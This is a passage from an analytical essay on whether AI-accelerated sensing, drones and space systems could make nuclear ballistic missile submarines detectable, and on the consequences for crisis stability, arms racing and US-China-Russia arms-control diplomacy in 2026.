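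His best evidence on drones is the US Navy's Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship that has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for long periods without human help. This shows that a machine can follow a submarine, which is easier than searching an ocean for one.

Stupples mentions that hiders could respond with quieter propulsion, decoys, and slower and deeper patrols, but doesn't estimate how much these would help. He calls his vision "technically ambitious" because temperature, salinity and the seabed distort signals, but he expects better AI models to reduce these problems. A better model of the water can correct for the bending of sound, but it can't restore a signal that has faded far below the noise.

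The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* is similarly confident, and urges the US military to assume that drones will eventually be able to track its SSBNs. It argues plausibly that an SSBN would struggle to detect a small, slow drone, which weakens the assumption that an SSBN would notice a pursuer. But the drone still has to hear the SSBN, and the Center says that drones first need better sonar and enough stored energy to operate without a mother ship.

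### Checking technologies one at a time

In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez asked what currently limits the detection of SSBNs and whether each new technology would remove that limit. Sanchez's answers, based on order-of-magnitude calculations, fall into three groups.

| Technology | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum sensors, advanced acoustic sensors | No meaningful gain | They don't address the present limits |
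| Space-based sensors, lidar | No meaningful gain | They need implausibly large advances |
| AI in passive sonar | Real but gradual gain | Results published so far are modest |

A more sensitive instrument may not help. If a hydrophone's own noise has a tenth of the power of the sea's noise, replacing it with a perfect hydrophone improves the signal-to-noise ratio by only 0.4 dB, because most of the noise comes from the sea and the perfect hydrophone picks that up too.

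Lidar is an example of how far space-based sensors would have to improve. By Stefanick's estimate, a satellite with a 2-kilowatt laser covers about 1.2 square kilometres a second, so covering the whole Earth once a day would take about 4,900 satellites. Depth is a harder limit. Bradbury and colleagues mention a Chinese project to find submarines by satellite lidar at depths of up to 500 metres. Even in very clear water, blue-green light loses about 2% of its strength per metre. Looking 500 metres down instead of 200 adds 600 metres to the round trip, which weakens the returning light more than 100,000-fold.

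Sanchez concludes in his article that a threat to SSBNs is "highly unlikely" to appear in the coming decades. A summary from Harvard's Belfer Center limits this conclusion to "currently survivable" forces. Under that wording, some SSBNs could already be vulnerable, such as a noisy boat that an SSN can follow out of port.

If Sanchez is right that most of the new sensors can't register an SSBN on patrol, fusing them wouldn't help much either. A sensor whose readings are equally likely with or without a submarine present has a likelihood ratio of 1, so adding it doesn't change the estimated odds that one is there. This would answer an objection Stupples could make, that the gain comes from combining technologies and not from any one of them.

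### Detecting is not tracking

| | Bradbury and colleagues | Stupples | Sanchez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Transparent by the 2050s | Possibly transparent in the 2030s | No threat in the coming decades |
| Hider's response | One issue of ten | Mentioned, not estimated | Matters little if the gains are small |
| What finders must do | Detect submarines | Locate them in real time | Make a disarming strike possible |
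| Navy in mind | Western navies, with variants for their opponents | Mostly Western examples | Those whose SSBNs are survivable now |
| Evidence | Public papers and the team's judgement | Prototypes and theoretical ranges | Unclassified research and physical estimates |

Bradbury and colleagues define a transparent ocean as one in which sensors can detect large, anomalous objects such as submarines. They don't require the finder to track the submarines or to detect all of them at the same time, so their forecast and Sanchez's could both come true.

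Suppose sensors detect each of five SSBNs at random moments, once a week on average. The submarines would be detectable, and by the Australian definition the ocean would arguably be transparent. But an attacker who needs positions less than six hours old would have a recent enough position for a particular SSBN only 3.5% of the time, and for all five at once about one time in 19 million. With hourly detections on average, the attacker would have all five positions about 99% of the time. For this reason, Mendenhall treats transparency as a continuous variable. A yes-or-no question does not distinguish weekly detections from hourly ones.

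Bradbury and colleagues expect favourable geography to matter less by the 2050s, which also fits poorly with the Australian figures. Removing the finder's geographical advantage lowers their estimate by nine points, slightly more than the eight-point effect of countermeasures. Their ten issues also leave out changes in the sea, such as the extra transmission loss that *Climate Change and Military Power* projects for parts of the North Atlantic.

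### What secrecy hides

Navies keep secret how much noise their submarines make and how far away their sonars can detect other vessels. Horowitz told the congressional commission that public information about China's undersea programmes was so limited that his conclusions were "necessarily tentative". The naval historian Norman Friedman, whose 2019 report appeared in the same Australian series as Bradbury's, took the opposite view, that SSBNs would probably become less vulnerable. According to The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology*, he worked from limited public evidence and deliberately avoided bold predictions.

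Secrecy weakens some of the arguments more than others. The cube law and the absorption of light in seawater are public, so the case against long-range magnetometers and deep lidar is fairly safe. The case that AI brings only gradual gains in sonar is weaker, because Sanchez inferred it from unclassified results, and navies have recordings of foreign submarines that public researchers lack. A navy that had made a large gain would have good reason to hide it. But navies also hide improvements in quieting, so it isn't obvious which way to correct for secrecy.

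Continued government spending on SSBNs is weak evidence that nobody can find them, even though governments can see secret data. The United States is spending more than $100 billion on new SSBNs, which suggests that its navy expects them to stay hidden. However, a government knows its own submarines and sonars much better than its opponent's. The Soviet Union kept building SSBNs while American submarines were following them, and seems not to have known how easy they were to hear.

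### A century of research in ten years

Sanchez's forecast in effect assumes that research continues at something like its normal pace. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 there would have been a century's worth of progress. The last of the 12 Columbia-class SSBNs would then start its first deployment facing sensing science about fifty years ahead of what its designers would have expected at the end of its life. The paper presents this as an illustration and does not predict when, or whether, it will happen.

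Suppose that better processing would normally gain finders 1 dB every four years, the rate used earlier to compare software with hulls. At ten times that rate, they would gain 25 dB in a decade, which would multiply detection range by 18 under spherical spreading. In Stefanick's campaign, ten SSNs that can hear a quiet SSBN from 2 km away have about a one in 6,000 chance of finding all five SSBNs within 60 days, but at 36 km the chance would be about 85%. The sceptics would be wrong if finders could achieve that gain and hiders did nothing.

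But better processing may not be able to provide 25 dB. No algorithm can outperform the likelihood-ratio test on a given recording. If present systems are 6 dB short of that limit, a programme ten times faster would reach it in about two and a half years, and processing could then improve no further. Getting the 25 dB from array gain instead would take more than 300 times as many hydrophones.

AI might also make the hardware cheap. The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-led research could make a counterforce strike, an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons, practical in the mid-2030s. In this scenario, either the United States or China gains a clear lead in AI and uses it to design and mass-produce systems that are now too expensive, including surveillance satellites and about 100,000 space-based interceptors. The leading country then strikes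 without warning in peacetime, when most nuclear weapons are in known places and only a few submarines are at sea. By pimpale's estimate, this would take two to five years once the lead was large enough.

The argument is strongest against objections based on cost. If an underwater drone cost $10 million, the 100,000 drones in Stefanick's estimate would cost $1 trillion. If AI cut the price by a factor of 100, they would cost $10 billion, which several states could afford. Cost is also the obstacle to building 4,900 lidar satellites. But cheaper production wouldn't make laser light reach deeper or extend the range of a drone's acoustic link. For now, as Jones and Victor argue for Brookings, physical limits keep the seas far from transparent.

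Missile defence is the other important step, because it could stop the missiles from a submarine the attacker missed. The defence would have to be very reliable. If it has a 90% chance of stopping each of an American SSBN's 20 missiles, independently, it has only a 12% chance of stopping all of them. At 99% per missile, that chance rises to 82%, assuming the defence destroys each missile before the warheads separate.

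### Sea trials and shipyards

Both versions of the argument need the whole process of research, testing and building to speed up, and some of it may not. pimpale accepts this and cites Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work. The rest of the work takes as long as before.

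| Share of the work AI accelerates | Overall speed-up if AI makes it 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI makes it instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

To make the whole programme ten times as fast, AI would have to cut at least 90% of it to almost nothing. If a new sonar takes ten years, with four for design and software, three for building and three for sea trials, making design and software ten times as fast still leaves a programme of 6.4 years.

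The essay expects AI systems to complete software tasks lasting several days on their own by the early 2030s. It bases this on extending a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Progress on such tasks speeds up software work, but building and sea trials soon account for most of the total time.

AI might shorten the trials, because better simulations could replace some of them and automated factories could build sensors faster. But a simulator can't reproduce the sound of a submarine that nobody has recorded. A detector also has to work in both winter and summer, so testing it fully in one sea takes most of a year unless recordings already exist. American drone makers are nowhere near a tenfold speedup either, as the delays to the Orca show. Morgan Bazilian of the Colorado School of Mines told O'Connor that a "robust industrial base for maritime drones does not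 yet exist" in America and its allies.

The OpenAI paper argues from recent AI research that deep learning will solve any problem where people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. But a finder can seldom measure its success against foreign SSBNs, because it rarely learns which ones it missed.

### Faster research for hiders

A hider can measure its success much more easily than a finder can. Johns Hopkins APL's *Submarine Survivability Program*, which works on keeping American attack and guided-missile submarines hidden, builds detailed models of how an enemy might detect them and checks the models in full-scale sea tests. The US Navy can run those tests on its own boats whenever it can spare them. A finder needs to test against its opponent's submarines, and the opponent won't cooperate. If AI speeds up analysis for both sides, the side that can run experiments sooner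 gains more.

Even with accelerated research, quieter hulls and propulsors would take years to build, so hiders would probably benefit first from better deception and only later from quieting. Finders' new arrays and drones would also take years to build, but their sonar software would not, and they could be ahead in that area for several years.

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, make the general point that the same technologies could help a state track submarines, deceive an adversary and protect its own forces. pimpale agrees that defenders usually have the easier task, but expects an attacker with better AI to answer each countermeasure faster than the defender can produce the next one.

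This depends on a long lead. The essay puts the present American lead over China at about seven months, while the build-up would take at least two years. If China stayed only seven months behind, it would have nearly the same research tools for most of that time, and it would probably notice the United States launching interceptors by the tens of thousands. The lead might grow if AI speeds up its own development, as the essay predicts. Russia is worse placed because it has no large AI industry and may have to rely on open models several years behind the best. But it keeps most of its SSBNs in bastions, where an attacker would have to place and protect its new sensors within reach of Russian forces.

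## What more detectable submarines would mean for nuclear stability

A government that believes its SSBNs have become easier to find may build more weapons, move its patrols or prepare to launch sooner, whether or not anyone could destroy its fleet. Analysts judge such changes by their effect on strategic stability.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when both fear that war is coming. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a stable situation as one in which two sides that want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike preemptively, so war happens only if someone chooses it.

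Arms-race stability means that neither side gains much by building more weapons, so neither has to keep up with the other. A change can help one kind of stability and harm the other. Sending twice as many SSBNs to sea makes a disarming strike harder, which helps in a crisis, but a rival may respond by building more hunters.

### How many warheads survive

A state with eight SSBNs at sea, each carrying 20 missiles with four warheads apiece, would have 640 warheads deployed. If an opponent sank seven boats at once, the last could still fire 80. President Trump said in November 2026 that a country needs far fewer: "You only need about ten", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

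The first warheads to land do the most damage, because later ones hit places already in ruins. Suppose a fleet of eight submarines carries 80 warheads each, and each warhead destroys 2% of the attacker's cities that are still standing. Then 80 warheads destroy about 80% of the cities, 160 destroy about 96%, and all 640 destroy nearly all of them. An attacker that sinks seven of the eight boats therefore prevents only about a fifth of the damage.

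The next table applies the same assumptions to an attacker who has the same chance of finding and sinking each boat, independently of the others. It leaves out land-based missiles, bombers and missile defence, and assumes that every surviving warhead reaches its target.

| Chance of sinking each boat | Warheads surviving, on average | Chance that at least one boat escapes | Attacker's cities destroyed, on average |
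|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 320 | 99.6% | 98% |
| 75% | 160 | 90% | 83% |
| 90% | 64 | 57% | 49% |
| 95% | 32 | 34% | 28% |
| 99% | 6 | 8% | 6% |

The average of 32 surviving warheads is a little misleading, because an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each boat would face none about two-thirds of the time and at least 80 otherwise. A country like Britain, which usually has one boat on patrol, would have no others at sea if that one were destroyed.

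### Who would strike first?

The last column also gives a rough measure of crisis stability. A leader who fears that the opponent is about to fire all 640 warheads, and who cares only about how many cities survive, can wait or strike first. Waiting loses nearly every city if the fear is correct and none if it is mistaken. Striking first loses the share in the last column either way, so it looks better only when the leader thinks the chance of an attack is higher than that share.

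If each boat had a 50% chance of being sunk, the leader would have to be 98% sure that an attack was coming before striking first made sense. If that chance were 90%, a leader who thought an attack was 50% likely would do slightly better by striking first. No real leader would decide on this basis alone, but with better detection, less fear could be enough to start a war. The opponent can do the same calculation, and so has more reason to be afraid.

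The state whose submarines are exposed instead faces pressure to fire its missiles before the enemy sinks them, which strategists call "use them or lose them". The pressure is weaker than the phrase suggests, because firing wouldn't protect the country and would bring on the attack its leaders feared. Fear of losing SSBNs is more likely to change a state's preparations than to make it fire at once.

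One such preparation is launch on warning, which means firing land-based missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Leaders with secure SSBNs can wait to see whether a warning is false. If a state had one serious false alarm every five years and a 1% chance of launching on each, its risk of starting a war by mistake over 20 years would be about 4%. If having vulnerable submarines made its leaders hastier and raised the chance of launching to 5%, the risk would be about 19%.

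States could also prepare for a disarming strike by letting commanders launch without fresh orders. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't respond. Arrangements like this make a disarming strike less attractive, but they also leave the decision to people who know less about what is happening.

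### Larger arsenals and busier bastions

Detectability acts on the arms race through simple arithmetic. If a navy wants S warheads to survive and expects to lose a fraction p of its boats, it must send to sea

N = S / (1 − p)

A navy that wants 240 surviving warheads needs 320 at sea if it expects to lose a quarter of its boats, 480 if it expects to lose half, and 2,400 if it expects to lose 90%. At 80 warheads a boat, carrying 2,400 would take 30 SSBNs. Few navies could afford that many, so beyond some level of detectability a state would probably put its money into other weapons.

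Building submarines takes years, but loading more warheads onto existing missiles is quicker. An SSBN can carry as many as 200 warheads, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast 80,000 Hours. A navy with 80 on each boat could more than double its warheads at sea without building another boat, though each boat would then be a more valuable target. No treaty now limits this between the United States and Russia, because New START, their last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports no negotiations on a successor. In it, Daryl Kimball proposes that the five main nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers.

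How long such a race lasts depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what each side must spend to offset the other's latest purchase. In the search campaign Stefanick analysed, each additional SSBN with its own patrol area requires two more SSNs to search for it at the same rate. The hider can therefore force the finder to spend heavily while navies hunt with SSNs, but cheap drones that could do the same job would reverse this.

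A navy can also widen its patrols to slow the search, but this may bring SSBNs closer to an opponent's coast, where their missiles leave less time for warning. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a submarine-launched missile on a flattened path can cover 2,000 km in about ten minutes. Keeping SSBNs in a more heavily defended bastion avoids this problem, but it places a state's most sensitive weapons among the conventional forces that an opponent would attack first in a war.

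### Could AI end mutual deterrence?

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction, in which any nuclear attack brings devastating retaliation, was ending. They repeated the warning in 2023, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. States protect nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, as with concrete missile silos, or by concealing them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles undermine hardening and better sensors undermine concealment, and they expect this to make counterforce strikes, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons, more practical.

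More accurate missiles make finding submarines more important, because if silos can no longer survive an attack, a state's ability to retaliate depends on weapons that it hides. Accuracy also allows smaller warheads that cause less fallout. Pimpale estimates that a future counterforce strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to order one. An attacker can sink submarines on patrol with ordinary torpedoes and kill only their crews.

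Locating a weapon is only part of the job, as Horowitz points out for truck-mounted missiles. The attacker must also pass on the position and hit the target before it moves. An SSBN at five knots travels about 4.6 km during a missile's 30-minute flight, so it could be anywhere in a circle of 67 square kilometres unless the attacker already has a drone or submarine following it.

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, makes the strongest case that a lead in AI could overcome such obstacles. His earlier, longer essay on counterforce set out the plan for satellites, drones and interceptors. In the newer article he argues that deterrence has lasted because a disarming strike costs too much, and that AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, defending is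 hopeless. If automated research and engineering cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the lagging country still paid $1 million for a missile, building more missiles would become the losing strategy.

Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold fall in cost is thin. It comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% or 22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for nothing, 31% to 51% of the cost would remain, so prices would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require cutting production costs by 70% to 80%. Pimpale anticipates this objection, arguing that much production work is also done at a desk and that the cost of expensive components comes mostly from engineering and testing. That could be true of satellites, but it is harder to believe of a quiet drone built to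 survive at depth. Lower prices also wouldn't make an SSBN's wake easier for radar to detect.

Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani take the opposing view in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026). They distinguish three ways to escape retaliation, each of which they consider very difficult: destroying every weapon, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, and shooting down the missiles that survive. Even a strike that destroyed 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would leave enough to cause damage that no American leader would accept, and nobody can rehearse the strike against the real target.

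Of the three, they think a cyberattack on communications is the most plausible. It might only delay retaliation, but that could give the attacker time to destroy the remaining submarines and mobile launchers. This is a real threat to SSBNs, since slow hunters benefit from any extra time. In Stefanick's campaign, though, the chance of finding all five SSBNs is only 9% after 60 days, so a delay of hours or days would help only an attacker that was already following nearly every boat.

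Lalwani and Winter-Levy also draw on history. The United States didn't use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, and it didn't attack the Soviet Union after becoming good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. These cases show that leaders don't seize every advantage, but they are weaker evidence about what leaders would do if they believed an attack was already on its way. Accepting a 5% chance of catastrophe is absurd when the alternative is peace, but a frightened leader may be comparing it with a war that seems certain.

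Both sides accept that timing matters. Winter-Levy says that dangerous periods could arise if AI advances faster than threatened states can adapt, including when bureaucracy slows them down. In Pimpale's more extreme scenario, one country holds a lead for years. The lagging state could respond by expanding its arsenal, sabotaging its rival's AI development or negotiating a treaty. Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign a treaty that helps only the other side. But the leader also benefits if the treaty persuades its rival not to adopt launch on warning, because under that policy a false alarm could lead the rival to fire on the leader's cities.

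### Acting on a belief

Fear of detection affects nuclear stability whether or not it is justified. Pimpale expects that states will enlarge their arsenals and shorten their decision times if they believe AI will weaken their deterrents, even before anyone has built the new systems. The Soviet Union did not know how easily the Americans could follow its SSBNs, so this real vulnerability caused less alarm than a false one might have done. A well-publicised simulation, like the Chinese one that gave submarines a 5% chance of escape, could frighten a government more than a secret sonar that works.

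Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that it can retaliate, the less likely it is to accept faster but less reliable AI systems in its nuclear forces. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted to automate than countries with safer forces. Russia's interest in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, also fits his argument, since Russia sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional weapons.

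His argument is plausible, but he says the evidence is too scarce for a strong claim. Russia has 11 SSBNs and a large land-based force and is still pursuing Poseidon, so the number of survivable weapons can't be the whole explanation. If he is right, sensors that protect SSBNs in a bastion would reduce nuclear risk in a second way, by giving Russia and China less reason to automate their launch procedures.

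Finders can also overestimate their own technology. Horowitz describes people trusting a new technology first too much, then too little, and later about as much as it deserves. The early stage worries him most because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement over one's own. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft after trusting a system that had misidentified them. An attacker that trusted its submarine detector too much could make a far worse mistake.

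A navy would struggle to prove through testing that it can find all of an opponent's ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). To be 95% confident that a detector finds at least 99% of them, it would need about 300 attempts in a row without a miss. Thirty successes in a row would only show that the detector finds at least about 90%, and at a 90% rate, at least one of eight boats would escape detection 57% of the time. The tests would also have to be against the opponent's boats, behaving as they would in war. Trailing the same few boats many times provides much weaker evidence than the number of successes suggests.

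### Sinking an SSBN by accident

A war could threaten SSBNs even if nobody intended to attack them, but in the 1980s the threat was deliberate. In its Maritime Strategy of 1986, the US Navy openly planned to send SSNs into Soviet bastions to attack SSBNs throughout a war. American strategy documents no longer emphasise this, but Stefanick notes some recent statements that suggest a similar aim. In 2018 the admiral commanding US forces in the Pacific said that China's armed SSBNs "must be countered", which could mean missile defence, hunting the submarines, or both.

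In a war over Taiwan, American SSNs would probably enter the South China Sea to sink Chinese attack submarines and ships. Passive sonar doesn't reliably distinguish an SSBN from other submarines. If 30 Chinese attack submarines and five Chinese SSBNs shared a bastion, and American SSNs sank five of the 35 at random, the chance of sinking at least one SSBN would be 56%. If they sank 20, the chance would be 99%.

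Better classifiers could reduce this risk. If software recognised 90% of the SSBNs that the hunters met, and the hunters let those go, the chance of sinking at least one SSBN in 20 encounters would fall to about 26%. This is one of the few ways better recognition of submarines could make nuclear war less likely. But a navy could also use the software to pick out SSBNs to attack, and its opponent couldn't tell which use it had chosen.

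China's leaders would also have to interpret what they saw. An SSN that destroys seabed sensors to protect itself does what it would do at the start of a campaign against SSBNs. An SSBN on patrol seldom transmits, so the government might not learn for days that it had lost one, and then might not know whether the cause was an attack, a mine or an accident. The delay would give leaders time to think, but they could still conclude that the boat had been attacked.

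David Logan, in a study that Stefanick cites, suggests that the United States may have to give up some conventional advantage to limit the risk of nuclear use, for example by restricting ASW against Chinese SSBNs. This could be a serious disadvantage, because Chinese attack submarines could escape attack if American crews avoided every contact that might be an SSBN. The restriction makes most sense early in a war, when neither side has yet decided to escalate, and it depends on classifiers that can tell SSBNs from other submarines well enough for crews to attack the others.

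### Why limits are hard to check under water

An agreement to limit strategic ASW would have to distinguish it from ordinary ASW, which uses mostly the same equipment. An SSN that hunts SSBNs can also protect an aircraft carrier, and a sonobuoy works against both SSNs and SSBNs. A cap on the number of SSNs would be fairly easy to check because satellites can count them in port, but satellites can't count hydrophones on the seabed or show what software a sonar is running. Finders can change software faster than any other part of the contest, so a limit on hardware alone might not cover the most important change.

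Patrol sanctuaries are sea areas that opposing hunters promise to stay out of. Violations would be hard to detect because SSNs are built to avoid detection. The bastion with ten active sensors described earlier would take 31 days on average to find an SSN in 600,000 square kilometres, and would have only a 20% chance of finding it within a week. A hundred sensors would raise that chance to 89%, but a navy with such a network has less need of the promise. An attacker would also know where to look if the agreement broke down. The United States, whose SSBNs already have most of two oceans to hide in, would gain little from a sanctuary of its own and would be promising to keep its submarines out of waters it might need in a war.

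Restraint in trailing SSBNs would reduce the risk of collisions and give crews less reason to suspect that an attack is near. Passive trailing is nearly impossible to police, because the SSBN's crew may never notice it. To prove it, a government that did notice would have to reveal where its SSBN had been and what its sonar could hear. A ban on following SSBNs with active sonar would be much easier to check, since the target hears every ping. Such a ban could prevent the most provocative kind of trailing, but it would not cover passive trailing, which is the most dangerous kind.

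A state can also reduce the danger on its own by keeping weapons on land and in the air, so that an attacker would have to defeat those and the submarines at once. An attacker with a 43% chance of sinking all eight SSBNs and a 50% chance of destroying every mobile missile launcher would succeed at both about 22% of the time if the two outcomes were independent. They may not be, because Pimpale expects the same radar satellites to search for both submarines and launchers. Lalwani answers that launchers can hide under netting, in tunnels and among decoys, which cost little and need no advanced technology.

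A mix of nuclear forces has drawbacks too. Silos are in known places, so a state that relies on them more has a stronger reason to launch on warning. Mobile launchers need roads and public consent, and Winter-Levy says that American politicians considered them unacceptable. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, and adding a second kind of weapon would be expensive for a country that already struggles to keep more than one boat at sea.

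Notification channels require the least from governments, because no government has to give up a capability. Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents" agreement modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, which made naval encounters slightly less dangerous by having the two sides share information. A navy whose drone followed an SSBN by mistake, or collided with one, could explain what happened before the other side guessed at its intentions. The other side might not believe the explanation, since outsiders can't see how much a drone decides for itself. Horowitz also expects the states least sure of their second-strike forces to be the least willing to sign limits on automation, even though their fears make those limits most useful.

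### What governments agreed in 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The phrase is as much about politics and economics as about weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. It reappeared as the first of the understandings that followed Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

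At the September summit, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A working crisis line could matter a great deal if an American SSN sank a Chinese SSBN by mistake.

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. In a joint statement they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" but set out no steps to limit arsenals. In his own remarks, Xi left out China's usual condition that America and Russia must make deep cuts before it will join arms control. That may be a small opening, although China has not necessarily dropped the condition.

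The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement Bessent described goes further than the November 2024 statement, in which China agreed with the United States that humans must control nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls the 2024 statement a valuable first step.

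Applied to submarines, the new promise would require a person to approve an attack on a contact that software had identified, but it wouldn't require that person to have the time or evidence to disagree. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) complains that "human in the loop" has no agreed definition and no means of enforcement. He wants nuclear states to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. An audit of launch procedures is conceivable, but no navy is likely to open its sonar software to inspection, because the inspectors would learn what it can and can't detect.

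No reported outcome of these meetings restricts the hunting of SSBNs. The disputes that crisis channels are meant to manage can also disrupt them. China and the United States last held nuclear arms-control talks in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.
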